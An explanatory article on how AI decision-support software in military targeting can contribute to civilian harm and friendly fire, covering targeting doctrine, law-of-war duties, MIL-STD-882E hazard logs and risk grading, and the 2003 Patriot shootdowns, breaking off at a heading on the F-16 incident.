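# Civilian harm and fratricide risk from AI decision support in targeting

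## Targeting, decision support and the language of system safety

AI decision support systems in targeting are software that armed forces use to find, rank, describe and check possible targets, while a person decides whether to attack. More and more of this software is built with machine learning. These systems do not fire weapons, but they can contribute to civilian harm and fratricide. Civilian harm is death, injury or damage that military operations cause to civilians or civilian objects. Fratricide, or friendly fire, is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

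System safety is the engineering discipline of working out how such accidents could happen before they do. Its practitioners ask what condition must exist, what must then go wrong, and which check should stop it. To apply these questions to targeting, readers need to know how militaries choose targets, what legal duties attackers have, and what engineers mean by a few terms they use more strictly than other people do.

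### From finding an object to checking the results

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines targeting as the process of selecting and prioritising targets and matching a suitable response to them. A target can be a building, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something intangible such as a computer account. National doctrines divide the process differently. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several of them into four phases, and software can be used in each.

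| Phase | What people do | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals | Commanders set the objectives of the campaign | Little so far; computer wargames may shape the goals indirectly |
| 2. Target identification | Analysts build target lists, check the intelligence and choose a means of attack | Nominate and rank targets, suggest a munition, search for civilian sites nearby |
| 3. Mission execution | Crews find, identify and attack the target | Track the target, report where it is, compare courses of action |
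| 4. Assessment | Staff judge what the attack achieved | Describe the damage, support the after-action report |

Most of the software in use now or in the near term is for the last three phases. In the second phase, a program might nominate a person because data on his daily movements resemble data on people already under suspicion. Target vetting, which checks that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current, also fits naturally in the second phase.

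American joint doctrine divides the same work into six phases. For example, a student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff separates the analysis of available weapons from the commander's decision to assign forces. The fifth phase, mission planning and force execution, contains a shorter loop for targets that appear at short notice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) abbreviates this loop as F2T2EA: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A crew or staff detects something, locates and identifies it, keeps it in view, chooses a weapon and obtains approval, attacks, and looks at the result. In June 2025 an Air Force squadron in Nevada tested an AI tool meant to speed up parts of this loop, according to *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

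The phases of targeting overlap and feed back into one another, so a mistake in one usually spreads to others. By the time a pilot sees the coordinates, several people and programs may have handled the claim that an enemy is there, and the pilot may have no way to tell which of them last examined the evidence.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention, while a decision support system gives its output to a person. According to Blanchard and Bruun, an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same error in a decision support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. The safety of decision support therefore depends heavily on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard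 the system's output.

Some outputs are easier to check than others. Software can describe an object ("this vehicle is an armoured fighting vehicle"), predict what a force will do next, or recommend a course of action such as an artillery strike. A user can compare a description with a photograph, but a recommendation may combine in one line a classification, a threat estimate and a choice of weapon, steps that separate people once handled. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a report that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned and prefaced with its own observations, warns that combining these steps can reduce the human role to approving or refusing a finished plan.

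Whether a system is decision support or an autonomous weapon also depends on its settings and its crew's habits. The same American Patriot air-defence missile system can run in manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, or in "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without the operator. Even in manual mode, a crew that approves every recommendation as it appears is operating something close to an autonomous weapon.

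Neither category requires machine learning. Older air-defence systems sort what their radars detect using rules written by engineers. For example, a rule might classify an object as a missile if it flies above a certain speed on a certain kind of path. A machine-learning system derives its own criteria from examples, and labels a new object by how closely it matches things that people labelled "missile" in the training data. The ICRC describes rule-based tools as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, and learned ones as probabilistic. This distinction is slightly loose, because many trained models also return the same answer every time. The difference that matters for safety is the source of the criteria. Engineers can read a written rule and check whether a friendly aircraft could ever satisfy it. They have to look for flaws in learned criteria mostly by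 testing, and the ICRC cautions that machine-learning systems can fail in ways that testing cannot anticipate. Written rules can also be wrong, and crews can trust them too much.

### Planned strikes and decisions made in seconds

American doctrine distinguishes deliberate targeting from dynamic targeting. In deliberate targeting, staff have time to put the target into a plan or a schedule of sorties. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for that and with late changes to planned ones. The U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with moving ones. Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and a fixed target such as a bridge becomes urgent if enemy troops are about to reach it sooner than expected.

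Neither term quite covers an engagement that a crew decides in seconds. Dynamic targeting can leave minutes or hours, and sometimes the option to wait. Houston Cantwell, a retired American brigadier general, described to Air & Space Forces Magazine flying an F-16 over an Afghan town one night in 2010 when gunmen there opened fire on the convoy below. The rules allowed him to bomb, but he and his wingman held off because of the civilians around the firing positions, and a gunship with more suitable weapons arrived fifteen minutes later. A ship's crew that sees a fast object closing on it does not have fifteen minutes. For a safety engineer, the useful distinction is whether an attack leaves time for a second look.

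Planned strikes mostly endanger civilians rather than friendly forces, because planners usually know where their own units are, and many of the buildings and people on their lists are in the middle of a civilian population. Weeks can pass between the identification of a building and the strike on it. David Deptula, a retired American general, told the magazine that planners in the 2015 campaign against ISIS in Syria spoke of waiting over 45 days for approval of a single target. He was complaining about excessive caution, but a building's occupants can also change during a wait that long. Italy's formal reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), a since-replaced edition of the alliance's targeting doctrine, says that forces must always obtain positive identification of the target during execution only when the targeting is dynamic. On that reading, a crew can attack a planned target based on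 an identification that someone else made earlier.

Staffs have two standard tools for keeping planned strikes away from civilians:

- **The no-strike list** records places and other entities that the command has designated as protected, such as certain civilian facilities. Germany insisted, in its own reservation to the NATO doctrine, that some entries are there for reasons of policy, so that an attack on a listed entity does not always break the law.
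- **A collateral damage estimate** forecasts the incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects that a given weapon would cause if it hit a given target.

The no-strike list can be out of date, and the estimate of civilian harm relies on the target having been identified correctly. If the "command post" is really a block of flats, the estimate does not count the people inside as civilians. Palantir, the American data company, has demonstrated software that searches a chosen radius around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The software always checks the no-strike list, and users can add more recent sources such as phone locations or social media photographs. This is Palantir's own account, and it does not include how many civilian sites the search misses.

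Engagements decided in seconds endanger both civilians and friendly forces. An object on the radar may be a missile, an airliner or a returning friendly aircraft, and the operators have to judge which from the sensor data and messages they already have. The main technical aid is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query to which a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply. A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because transponders fail, crews enter the wrong codes, and civilian aircraft do not carry military codes.

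People disagree about how much the slower checks will matter in a large war. Deptula argues that tools for sparing civilians suit campaigns with a handful of strikes a day but have little place in a war with China, where he expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets daily and commanders in deep bunkers away from civilians. A Defense Department official who spoke anonymously to the magazine expected higher risk to civilians when forces rely on speed, and added that Chinese jamming could push weapons off course. Deptula's point is fair for commanders in bunkers, but it does not cover the many other targets he expects, and staff would have less time to vet each one.

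### What the law of war asks

The same legal duties apply whatever the pace. They appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and, for states outside that treaty, largely in customary law. The people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take all feasible precautions to avoid harm to civilians, or at least to minimize it. They may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and they must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military.

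"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time. A staff with three weeks can order new photographs and ask who uses the building, while a crew with forty seconds can call the aircraft on the radio and check its IFF reply. The duty to verify therefore requires much more before a planned strike, and a staff that skips an easy check cannot use the urgency of combat as an excuse.

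The ICRC holds that these judgements are for humans to make, though they may use computer analysis to inform them. Commanders have to weigh information from all available sources, so the ICRC considers it unlikely that anyone could meet this obligation by relying on the output of a single system. Its interpretation is influential but does not bind states. States have not settled whether every such system needs the legal review that the Protocol requires for new weapons. According to Blanchard and Bruun, autonomous weapons clearly need this review, but it is less certain whether targeting software does.

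All these rules protect civilians. Protection against friendly fire comes mainly from doctrine, procedures and equipment such as IFF.

### The vocabulary of safety, in one example

In a hypothetical case, a militia once stored rockets in a warehouse. It left two years ago, and a charity has since opened a clinic there. The target database still lists the building as a rocket store, and a program that ranks targets puts it near the top of the morning's list.

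The outdated record is the hazard. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the American standard for this kind of analysis, known to engineers as MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as "a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event" resulting in death, injury or damage. A hazard can sit in a database for years without hurting anyone. The mishap is the harmful event itself, here a bombing that kills patients. The pathway is the series of steps from the hazard to the mishap. Nobody updates the record, the program ranks it, a search of the no-strike list finds nothing because nobody has added the clinic, an analyst approves the target, and a crew attacks. The standard defines risk as a combination of the mishap's severity and probability, and uses tables to convert the two into a grade.

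A strike fits these definitions a little awkwardly. Rodriguez (2012), in a conference presentation titled *MIL-STD-882E*, explains that the standard's drafters wrote "unplanned" to stress that mishaps are typically not planned events. The attack on the warehouse was planned, and the bomb hit what the crew aimed at. But the standard defines a mishap by unintentional death or damage, and nobody intended to kill the clinic's patients, so the attack qualifies as a mishap. Civilian deaths that a commander foresaw and accepted as proportionate fit much less well, and are mainly a matter for the legal assessment. The standard did not define civilian harm until a September 2023 amendment, which Hales (2023) describes in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*.

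A safeguard, which the standard calls a "mitigation measure", is anything that removes the hazard or makes the mishap less likely or less severe. The Department of Defense ranks safeguards by effectiveness. Designing the hazard out comes first, followed by other design changes, engineered features that interrupt the sequence, and warning devices. Procedures, training, signs and protective equipment form the last group, and the Department advises against relying on that group alone where a mishap could kill. In the example, an engineered feature could block the program from ranking any record that no analyst has confirmed in the past month. A warning could alert the analyst when many phones gather at the site every morning. An analyst who looks over the list before approving it is following a procedure, so on a plain reading human review, the safeguard that militaries cite most readily, belongs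 to the weakest group.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. An analyst may still confirm the warehouse from a blurred image, or the clinic may open the day after the check. The 2012 standard dropped the term, and Rodriguez gives two reasons. The older concept called for someone to accept the risk at only one point, and it encouraged programmes to declare hazards "closed" and stop looking for improvements. The term is still useful as long as it describes the current risk and not a final figure.

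Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. An analyst shows this bias if he approves a target because the program ranked it highly, despite having last week's photograph open on a second screen with ambulances in the yard. If there is no such photograph and nothing else contradicts the record, the analyst has not made that kind of error. Training people to be more sceptical will then do little good, because the analyst needs fresher data. The ICRC notes that over-reliance is especially likely when the output matches what the user already expects, such as a rocket store in a district known for militias.

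People can override decision-support software in two directions. An analyst who sees ambulances at a site can reject a recommendation to strike, which saves the clinic there, or a commander can go ahead with the strike despite a warning that a crowd gathers there every morning, which destroys it. The direction alone does not determine which choice is right. A warning may be false, and a recommendation to hold fire may be correct. An air-defence operator who rejects that recommendation because a track looks hostile can shoot down a friendly aircraft that the software had identified correctly.

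## How a hazard log works under the American military safety standard

A hazard log is engineers' running record of every hazard they have found in a system. Each entry lists the hazard's causes, the harm it could lead to, the safeguards that reduce the risk, the evidence for those safeguards, and who has accepted the remaining risk. American military programmes keep their logs according to MIL-STD-882E, the safety standard used for the definitions above. The method can handle targeting software, but a hazard's grade depends heavily on a few choices that the standard leaves to the people filling in the log.

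### The edition in force

Change 1 amended the 2012 standard in September 2023. The Pentagon has also been working since 2021 to replace or fully revise the standard. According to Hales, a joint working group identified 31 non-government standards that might replace it. Only one looked viable, and the group rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require approval before a programme exposes people to a hazard.

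The group then looked for gaps in 882E itself and had found 62 by 2024, according to Chris DeLuca, the Pentagon's director of specialty engineering. A new edition, 882F, was to follow if the Department approved it, but it does not seem to have appeared. In June 2026 a commercial catalogue still listed the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is 882E with Change 1, as current. A safety supplement that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued on 1 May also still cites 882E. The tables below come from the 2012 text, and none of the changes Hales lists alters them.

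The standard binds a contractor only if the contract calls for it. The Pentagon's own engineers have a more general duty. DeLuca and Vega (2024) point out in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* that a separate instruction requires the lead engineer on a defence programme to apply the standard's method to hazards in the system.

### The eight steps

The Department of Defense divides the work into eight steps, which a programme can repeat as its design changes.

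1. The programme manager and the contractor write down how they will handle hazards and which requirements apply, and they set up the log. Since Change 1, the standard's examples of such requirements include civilian harm mitigation.
2. They search for hazards in the hardware, the software, the connections between systems and the way people use them. Records of past accidents and experience with similar systems help. An engineer would enter the outdated warehouse record from the earlier example here, ideally before it had hurt anyone.
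3. They grade each hazard by the severity and probability of the mishap it could cause.
4. They list possible safeguards and estimate how far each would reduce the risk.
5. They choose among the safeguards, weighing cost, feasibility and effectiveness, and put them in place.
6. They check that each safeguard exists and that it works, through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection.
7. Before the system puts anyone at risk, an authority whose seniority depends on the risk level accepts what remains. For the two highest levels, a representative of the users must formally agree.
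8. After fielding, the programme office keeps the log up to date. If accident reports or user feedback show that a risk is higher than the log states, the authority has to accept the revised risk.

Step 6 is harder for a human safeguard than for a mechanical one. If the safeguard is an analyst who reviews the target list, a signed procedure shows that the review exists, but showing that it works requires a trial in which the organisers know which targets are wrong.

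### What an entry contains

Every log must record the hazard, the associated mishap, the risk assessments, the safeguards considered and chosen, the hazard's status, the verification of any risk reduction, and each acceptance of risk. One optional task, if the contract names it, also requires the log to record the system and subsystem, the software release, the relevant requirements, the mode of operation, the causes and effects, the person responsible, and a history of changes.

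An entry can have up to three kinds of risk grade. The initial risk is the first assessment, which stays fixed as a baseline. The target risk is the level the programme manager plans to reach. The event risk applies to one configuration on one occasion, such as a test or the first fielding.

The software release field is a weak point for targeting tools because target data can change every day without a new release. A programme that reopened its entries only at each release could miss an outdated database. The standard defines software as both computer instructions and computer data, so an engineer could reasonably treat a large update to the target records as a software change.

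### Severity, probability and the matrix

| Severity | Death, injury or illness | Environmental damage | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put three or more people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
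| 3. Marginal | One or more lost working days | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | No lost working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

A hazard falls into a severity category if it could meet any one of that category's criteria. A single death is enough for the highest category, so a strike that kills a farmer has the same severity in the log as one that kills a hundred people in a shelter.

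The next table combines the probability levels with the risk matrix. The numbers come from an optional appendix. The mandatory text describes the levels in words and gives a number only for "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million.

| Probability | In the life of one item | Example number | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent | Likely to occur often | 0.1 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
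| B. Probable | Will occur several times | 0.01 to under 0.1 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C. Occasional | Likely to occur sometime | 0.001 to under 0.01 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D. Remote | Unlikely, but possible | 0.000001 to under 0.001 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E. Improbable | So unlikely that it may never occur | Under 0.000001 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
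| F. Eliminated | Cannot occur | None | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

Engineers write a grade as a code, such as 1D for a catastrophic mishap with a remote probability, which is a Serious risk. A hazard that could kill someone never drops below Medium unless the programme removes it altogether, and training, doctrine or warnings cannot justify the "eliminated" level. The "remote" band is so wide that a programme could make a deadly accident five hundred times rarer without changing its grade.

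### How much checking the software gets

Engineers can use the record of similar valves to estimate how often a valve will fail. They usually have no such record for a software function, which tends to be specific to one application. The standard therefore bases the amount of checking on how bad the mishap could be and how much control the software has. Together these give a "software criticality index", in which 1 requires the most checking. The table shows the index for software whose errors could kill people.

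| Control category | What the software does | Index | Minimum checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no way for anyone or anything to step in safely | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to step in, or shows information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | The same |
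| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | The same without the code |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information to an operator, who does not have to act to avoid a mishap | 3 | Requirements and architecture only, plus in-depth safety testing |
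| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls anything nor supplies information that matters for safety | 5 | None |

Software that attacked the clinic by itself would need an analysis of its design and code. If the same software recommends the clinic to an analyst and counts as influential, the standard does not require that analysis, although the same patients could die. A programme that skips the required work must record the software's contribution to risk as High in the first case (index 1), but only as Medium in the second (index 3).

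The table of tasks is also very brief. Smith notes that it does not specify which documents and evidence each kind of analysis should produce. A joint software safety handbook contains that detail, though not in one place. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives further guidance on carrying out the tasks.

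### Whether "influential" is the right label

An engineer could defend placing most targeting software in either the influential category or category 3, which carry different indexes. The software seems to fit the influential category because it supplies information, a person decides, and nobody dies if the person does nothing. But that category covers "safety-related" information, a term that the Department of Defense reserves for marginal and negligible mishaps. Information that could get someone killed is "safety-critical", and software that supplies it for critical decisions falls under category 3, with index 2. Category 3, however, is meant for systems with several independent safeguards, which a targeting staff may not have. The official table also gives an index for influential software with catastrophic consequences, which would be pointless if the influential category excluded such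 software.

The software's category also depends on how the staff approve targets. If a target can't enter the strike plan until an analyst approves it, doing nothing is safe. If it enters the plan unless somebody objects, the software no longer fits the influential category, because someone has to act to prevent the mishap.

The argument for less stringent requirements on influential software is that a person can catch an error before it causes harm. The strength of this protection depends on how many errors the person catches. Suppose the software wrongly recommends two targets in every 1,000. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of these errors lets through one wrong strike in every 5,000 targets. A reviewer who catches none lets through ten, as many as if the software had fired the weapons itself. The definitions of the control categories do not distinguish between these two reviewers.

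Operators may rarely disagree with accurate software even if they check it carefully. If two in 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer would reject only two and an inattentive one would reject none, so their records would look almost the same. The rate of disagreement is more informative when the software is known to be poor. If a tenth of its recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject 1 percent, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. For accurate software, a programme has to plant known errors in a trial and count how many reviewers catch, as some of the experiments described later did.

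An optional appendix of the standard offers another way to credit human checks, by counting the barriers between a software defect and a catastrophic outcome. If there is only one independent interlock or human action, the risk is Serious. With two it is Medium, and with three it can be Low. A strike that needs approval from an analyst, a lawyer and a commander might therefore be graded Low, provided the three approvals are independent. If each approver separately caught 90 percent of errors, only one error in 1,000 would get past all three. If all three read the same outdated record, they would tend to miss the same errors, and together they could catch little more than 90 percent.

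There are reasonable arguments for the lower index. Safety engineers have limited time and should spend it first on software that can kill without anyone's agreement. Influential software still gets in-depth safety testing. A higher index would require more analysis of the code, but that would not have saved the clinic, because the program worked correctly. The problem lies in the data, which included a false record, and in the review.

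The lower index seems justified for planned strikes if reviewers have time and separate evidence, and if someone has measured how many errors they catch. Without that measurement, a high rate of agreement does not justify relaxing the checks, and it would be safer to assume that the software's errors reach the weapon. The semi-autonomous category often fits decisions made in seconds better, since it explicitly includes displays that call for an immediate response.

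### Whether a mistaken strike counts as a mishap

If a strike on the clinic is not a "mishap", the outdated record is not a hazard under the standard, and nobody has to log it or accept its risk. On the reading given earlier, the strike is a mishap because the deaths were unintentional. The definition's last sentence extends the term to environmental damage from planned events, which might imply that other harm from a planned attack is excluded. But according to a 2012 briefing by the NDIA, an American defence-industry association, that sentence was added so that environmental specialists could use the standard's method. This purpose is unrelated to combat, which weakens the case for excluding the strike.

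Change 1 strengthens the case for including such strikes, but leaves some doubt. It defines civilian harm as casualties and damage from military operations during hostilities, which must include deliberate attacks. The foreword now names reducing civilian harm as an aim, but lists it next to protecting personnel from accidental death, as if the two were separate. Hales reports no change to the definition of mishap. She also quotes the Pentagon action item that led to the amendment, whose only examples are weapon features for making a munition safe, aborting it after launch, and adjusting its explosive yield. The same action plan covered target misidentification under a different objective, so the officials who ordered the change were probably thinking more about munitions than about target lists.

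DeLuca and Vega come closer to targeting software, presenting the amended standard alongside AI-enabled targeting tools and no-strike databases as ways for engineers to reduce civilian harm. They also summarise the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which calls for testing and safety standards that focus on reducing the risk of "unintended engagements". That phrase fits an attack on a misidentified building well, but the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Neither Hales nor DeLuca and Vega cite an official ruling on whether a deliberate attack on the wrong target is a mishap. The better reading is that it is, and a programme can avoid the argument by listing civilian deaths from misidentification as a mishap in its safety plan.

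### An illustrative entry for an outdated target record

The following entry and all its figures are invented for illustration. It assumes that 1 record in 500 wrongly lists a civilian building as a target, that vetting catches 90 percent of these errors, and that the unit attacks every target that passes.

| Field | Entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The target database lists a building as a rocket store, but it is now a clinic |
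| System and subsystem | Target-ranking program; target records |
| Applicability | Software release 4.2, with the database as of 1 March |
| Requirements | Civilian harm mitigation; currency of target intelligence |
| System mode | Planned strikes |
| Causes | Nobody updated the record after the militia left; the program ranks records of any age; the no-strike list omits the clinic |
| Effects | The program ranks the clinic highly, an analyst approves it, and a crew attacks it |
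| Mishap | Unintentional death of civilians (Catastrophic) |
| Software criticality | Category 4, index 3. The safety engineer disagrees and proposes category 3, index 2 |
| Initial risk | 1A, High: 86 percent chance of at least one wrong strike in 1,000 targets, without vetting |
| Event risk | 1A, High: 18 percent chance in 1,000 targets, for fielding with vetting |
| Target risk | 1B, High: 2 percent chance in 1,000 targets, with vetting and the proposed block |
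| Safeguards | Chosen: vetting. Proposed: a block on records that no analyst has confirmed for 30 days, which should remove nine in ten of the wrong ones |
| Status | Open |
| Verification method | Audit of randomly chosen records; trial with outdated records planted among the targets |
| Responsible | Database manager, targeting staff; safety engineer, programme office |
| Risk acceptance | None yet. The authority for High risks must sign, and the users' representative must agree |
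| History | 3 March: entry opened. 20 March: vetting added. 2 April: block proposed |

Errors occur at a rate of 1 in 500, and vetting misses a tenth of them, which leaves 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002 wrong strikes per target, or 1 in 5,000. The chance of getting through 1,000 targets without a wrong strike is 0.9998^1000, or about 82 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 18 percent. All three grades in the entry are High, even though the safeguards together cut the expected number of wrong strikes from two to 0.02.

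The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often come in groups, for example when a single old survey supplied the records for a whole district. With grouped errors, the expected number of wrong strikes after vetting would still be 0.2 per 1,000 targets, but fewer campaigns would have any wrong strikes, and those that did would have several.

Both the error rate and the vetting figure need evidence. If the figure of 1 in 500 came from an audit that found one wrong record among 500, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90, at 95 percent confidence. The vetting figure matters just as much because the risk, counted per target, falls from High to Serious only if vetting catches more than half of the wrong records.

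### The denominator problem

A probability needs a denominator, which is the amount of activity over which engineers count mishaps. In the standard's appendix, the Department of Defense suggests several, including missile firings, flight hours, years of service and the life of one item. The choice of denominator can determine a targeting tool's grade. The table below applies different denominators to the same system with the same vetting. It assumes that the system re-ranks its list every hour and that a target stays on the list for ten days.

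| Denominator | Chance of a wrong strike | Probability level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hourly ranking of one target | 0.0000008 | Improbable | Medium |
| One target | 0.0002 | Remote | Serious |
| A day's list of 20 targets | 0.004 | Occasional | High |
| A week's list of 140 targets | 0.028 | Probable | High |
| A campaign of 1,000 targets | 0.18 | Frequent | High |

The risk becomes High at only six targets. An engineer used to quoting aircraft risks per flight hour might, in good faith, count per ranking or per target and arrive at a lower grade. A less senior official could then accept the risk.

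The risk per target lets a programme compare two tools, or a tool with a staff working by hand, when they handle different numbers of targets. But it is a poor basis for deciding whether to field a tool, because it ignores the number of targets attacked. If software helps a staff attack ten times as many targets at the same risk per target, the expected number of wrong strikes also rises tenfold.

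The mandatory wording also supports using a longer period, because it describes probability over the life of an item or across a whole fleet. A targeting system that handled 10,000 targets in its life would produce two wrong strikes on average, which is High under any sensible reading. The standard requires programmes to document every numerical definition of probability they use, and an official about to accept a Serious or Medium risk should check those definitions first.

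### Guidance on machine learning

The outdated record would be just as dangerous in a program with hand-written rules. Machine learning adds its own hazards, which the standard does little to address. Green, giving a personal view at a 2023 conference, noted that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. Its checking tasks require a written specification, which a trained model largely lacks. Analyzing the code can confirm that the model runs as intended, but not whether it has learned to tell a rocket store from a grain store.

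Some official guidance exists outside the standard. The USAF Center of Excellence for Airworthiness' *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) describes what Air Force programme offices should expect when they adapt airworthiness criteria for AI. It covers safety-critical functions in air systems, not the choice of targets. In 2024, DeLuca and Vega described an online course that teaches safety engineers to evaluate AI, using the amended standard and a separate document about machine learning and the rigour of checking. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a webinar on Army aviation, still described the policies and regulations in this area as lacking detailed guidance. A paper by Jin (2025), who works for the Defense Department, proposes a process and definitions for AI assurance, but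 it is not official policy.

The most direct link to civilian harm comes from the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office that supports commands and the military services on the subject. In *AI & SE*, a September 2024 presentation, Mahanty, one of the centre's division directors, called on engineers to connect AI failure modes and risk management "more explicitly to civilian harm risks". He listed six failure modes in three groups: data, human-machine interaction, and hostile action. The examples in the table illustrate how each could become a log entry.

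| Failure mode | Example of a hazard to log |
|---|---|
| Incidental correlation | The model associates rows of tents with army camps, because few of its training images showed refugee camps |
| False positive | The model labels a water tanker as a missile launcher |
| Lack of transparency | The analyst sees a score of 94 but not the two-year-old report behind it |
| Excessive trust | Analysts stop opening the photographs because the model is usually right |
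| False data injection | An enemy plants phone records that place a commander in a family's home |
| Environmental manipulation | A militia parks decoy launchers beside a school |

Mahanty also asked for civilian harm to be part of design, training, testing and evaluation, and for engineers to use data from systems in service to revise the design and operating procedures. Those data would help to estimate how often each failure occurs and how often people catch it. Each of these entries needs both figures, but they are rarely available for a new system.

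## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The U.S. Army had operated its Patriot air-defence system for nineteen years when the invasion of Iraq began in March 2003. During the invasion, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, and an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. Patriot classified aircraft and missiles using criteria that engineers had written rather than machine learning, and it applied those criteria to each track, the running record of an object on radar.

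In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes Patriot's manual mode as semi-automatic and its auto-fire mode as automatic, and notes that an operator can still stop a shot in automatic mode. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where little else flies. Patriot covers lower airspace that is often full of friendly aircraft, but the Army kept the automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to handle each step of an engagement.

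### The Tornado

A Patriot missile destroyed an RAF Tornado at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March as it was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The RAF names the two men who died as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot system had classified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. Such a missile would have threatened the Patriot battery, and the rules of engagement allowed the battery's crew to fire in self-defence.

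*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis, summarises the British inquiry into the loss. The Tornado was descending steeply, as aircraft often do when landing in a war zone, and its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were broad because they had to cover missiles from all over the world.

The battery crew had few ways to check the classification. The system sent an encrypted IFF query, known as Mode 4, and got no reply. Mode 1, which is simpler, could have provided a second check, but nobody had loaded its codes at the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had no data link to battalion headquarters and could not see the wider air picture. They could speak to headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery,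 which was too slow for this decision.

The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because of a power fault that triggered no warning in the cockpit. A missing IFF reply was one of the software's criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew's check relied on the same missing reply, so the failure undermined both the classification and the check.

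The British inquiry put the crew's decision time at about a minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. The figures may cover different parts of the engagement. A minute would have let the crew wait for more radar data, after which the inquiry thought the system might have reclassified the track, whereas ten seconds would have left them time to do little except accept or reject the classification.

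This was probably not automation bias in the strict sense, because the crew had little independent evidence that the machine was wrong. An operator who knew which missiles Iraq had, or how aircraft approached Ali Al Salem, might have questioned the track. But the crew's training covered generic threats and did not teach them to recognise false alarms.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado loss, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any shot.

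The following week, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, a newer type with its own seeker, homed in on the F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

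In an earlier account, Hawley says the system misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. The later version is more detailed, and it changes which safeguards could have worked. If the track was false, the crews were not judging the aircraft, so a working IFF set on the F/A-18 would not have shown them the error.

The crews could check which mode the batteries were in, and they could still abort the interceptor in flight. There is no published figure for how long they had, but ballistic missile engagements usually leave very little time. An Army board of inquiry decided there was enough evidence to abort and recommended reprimanding the tactical director. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. He also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an F/A-18.

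The safeguard that failed was the standby procedure, which stopped the system from firing only until somebody gave a routine order to prepare. That order then had the same effect as an order to fire. The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to explicitly consent to each engagement (*Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Weapon Safe is an engineered feature, which the Pentagon ranks as a stronger kind of safeguard than a procedure.

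### The F-16

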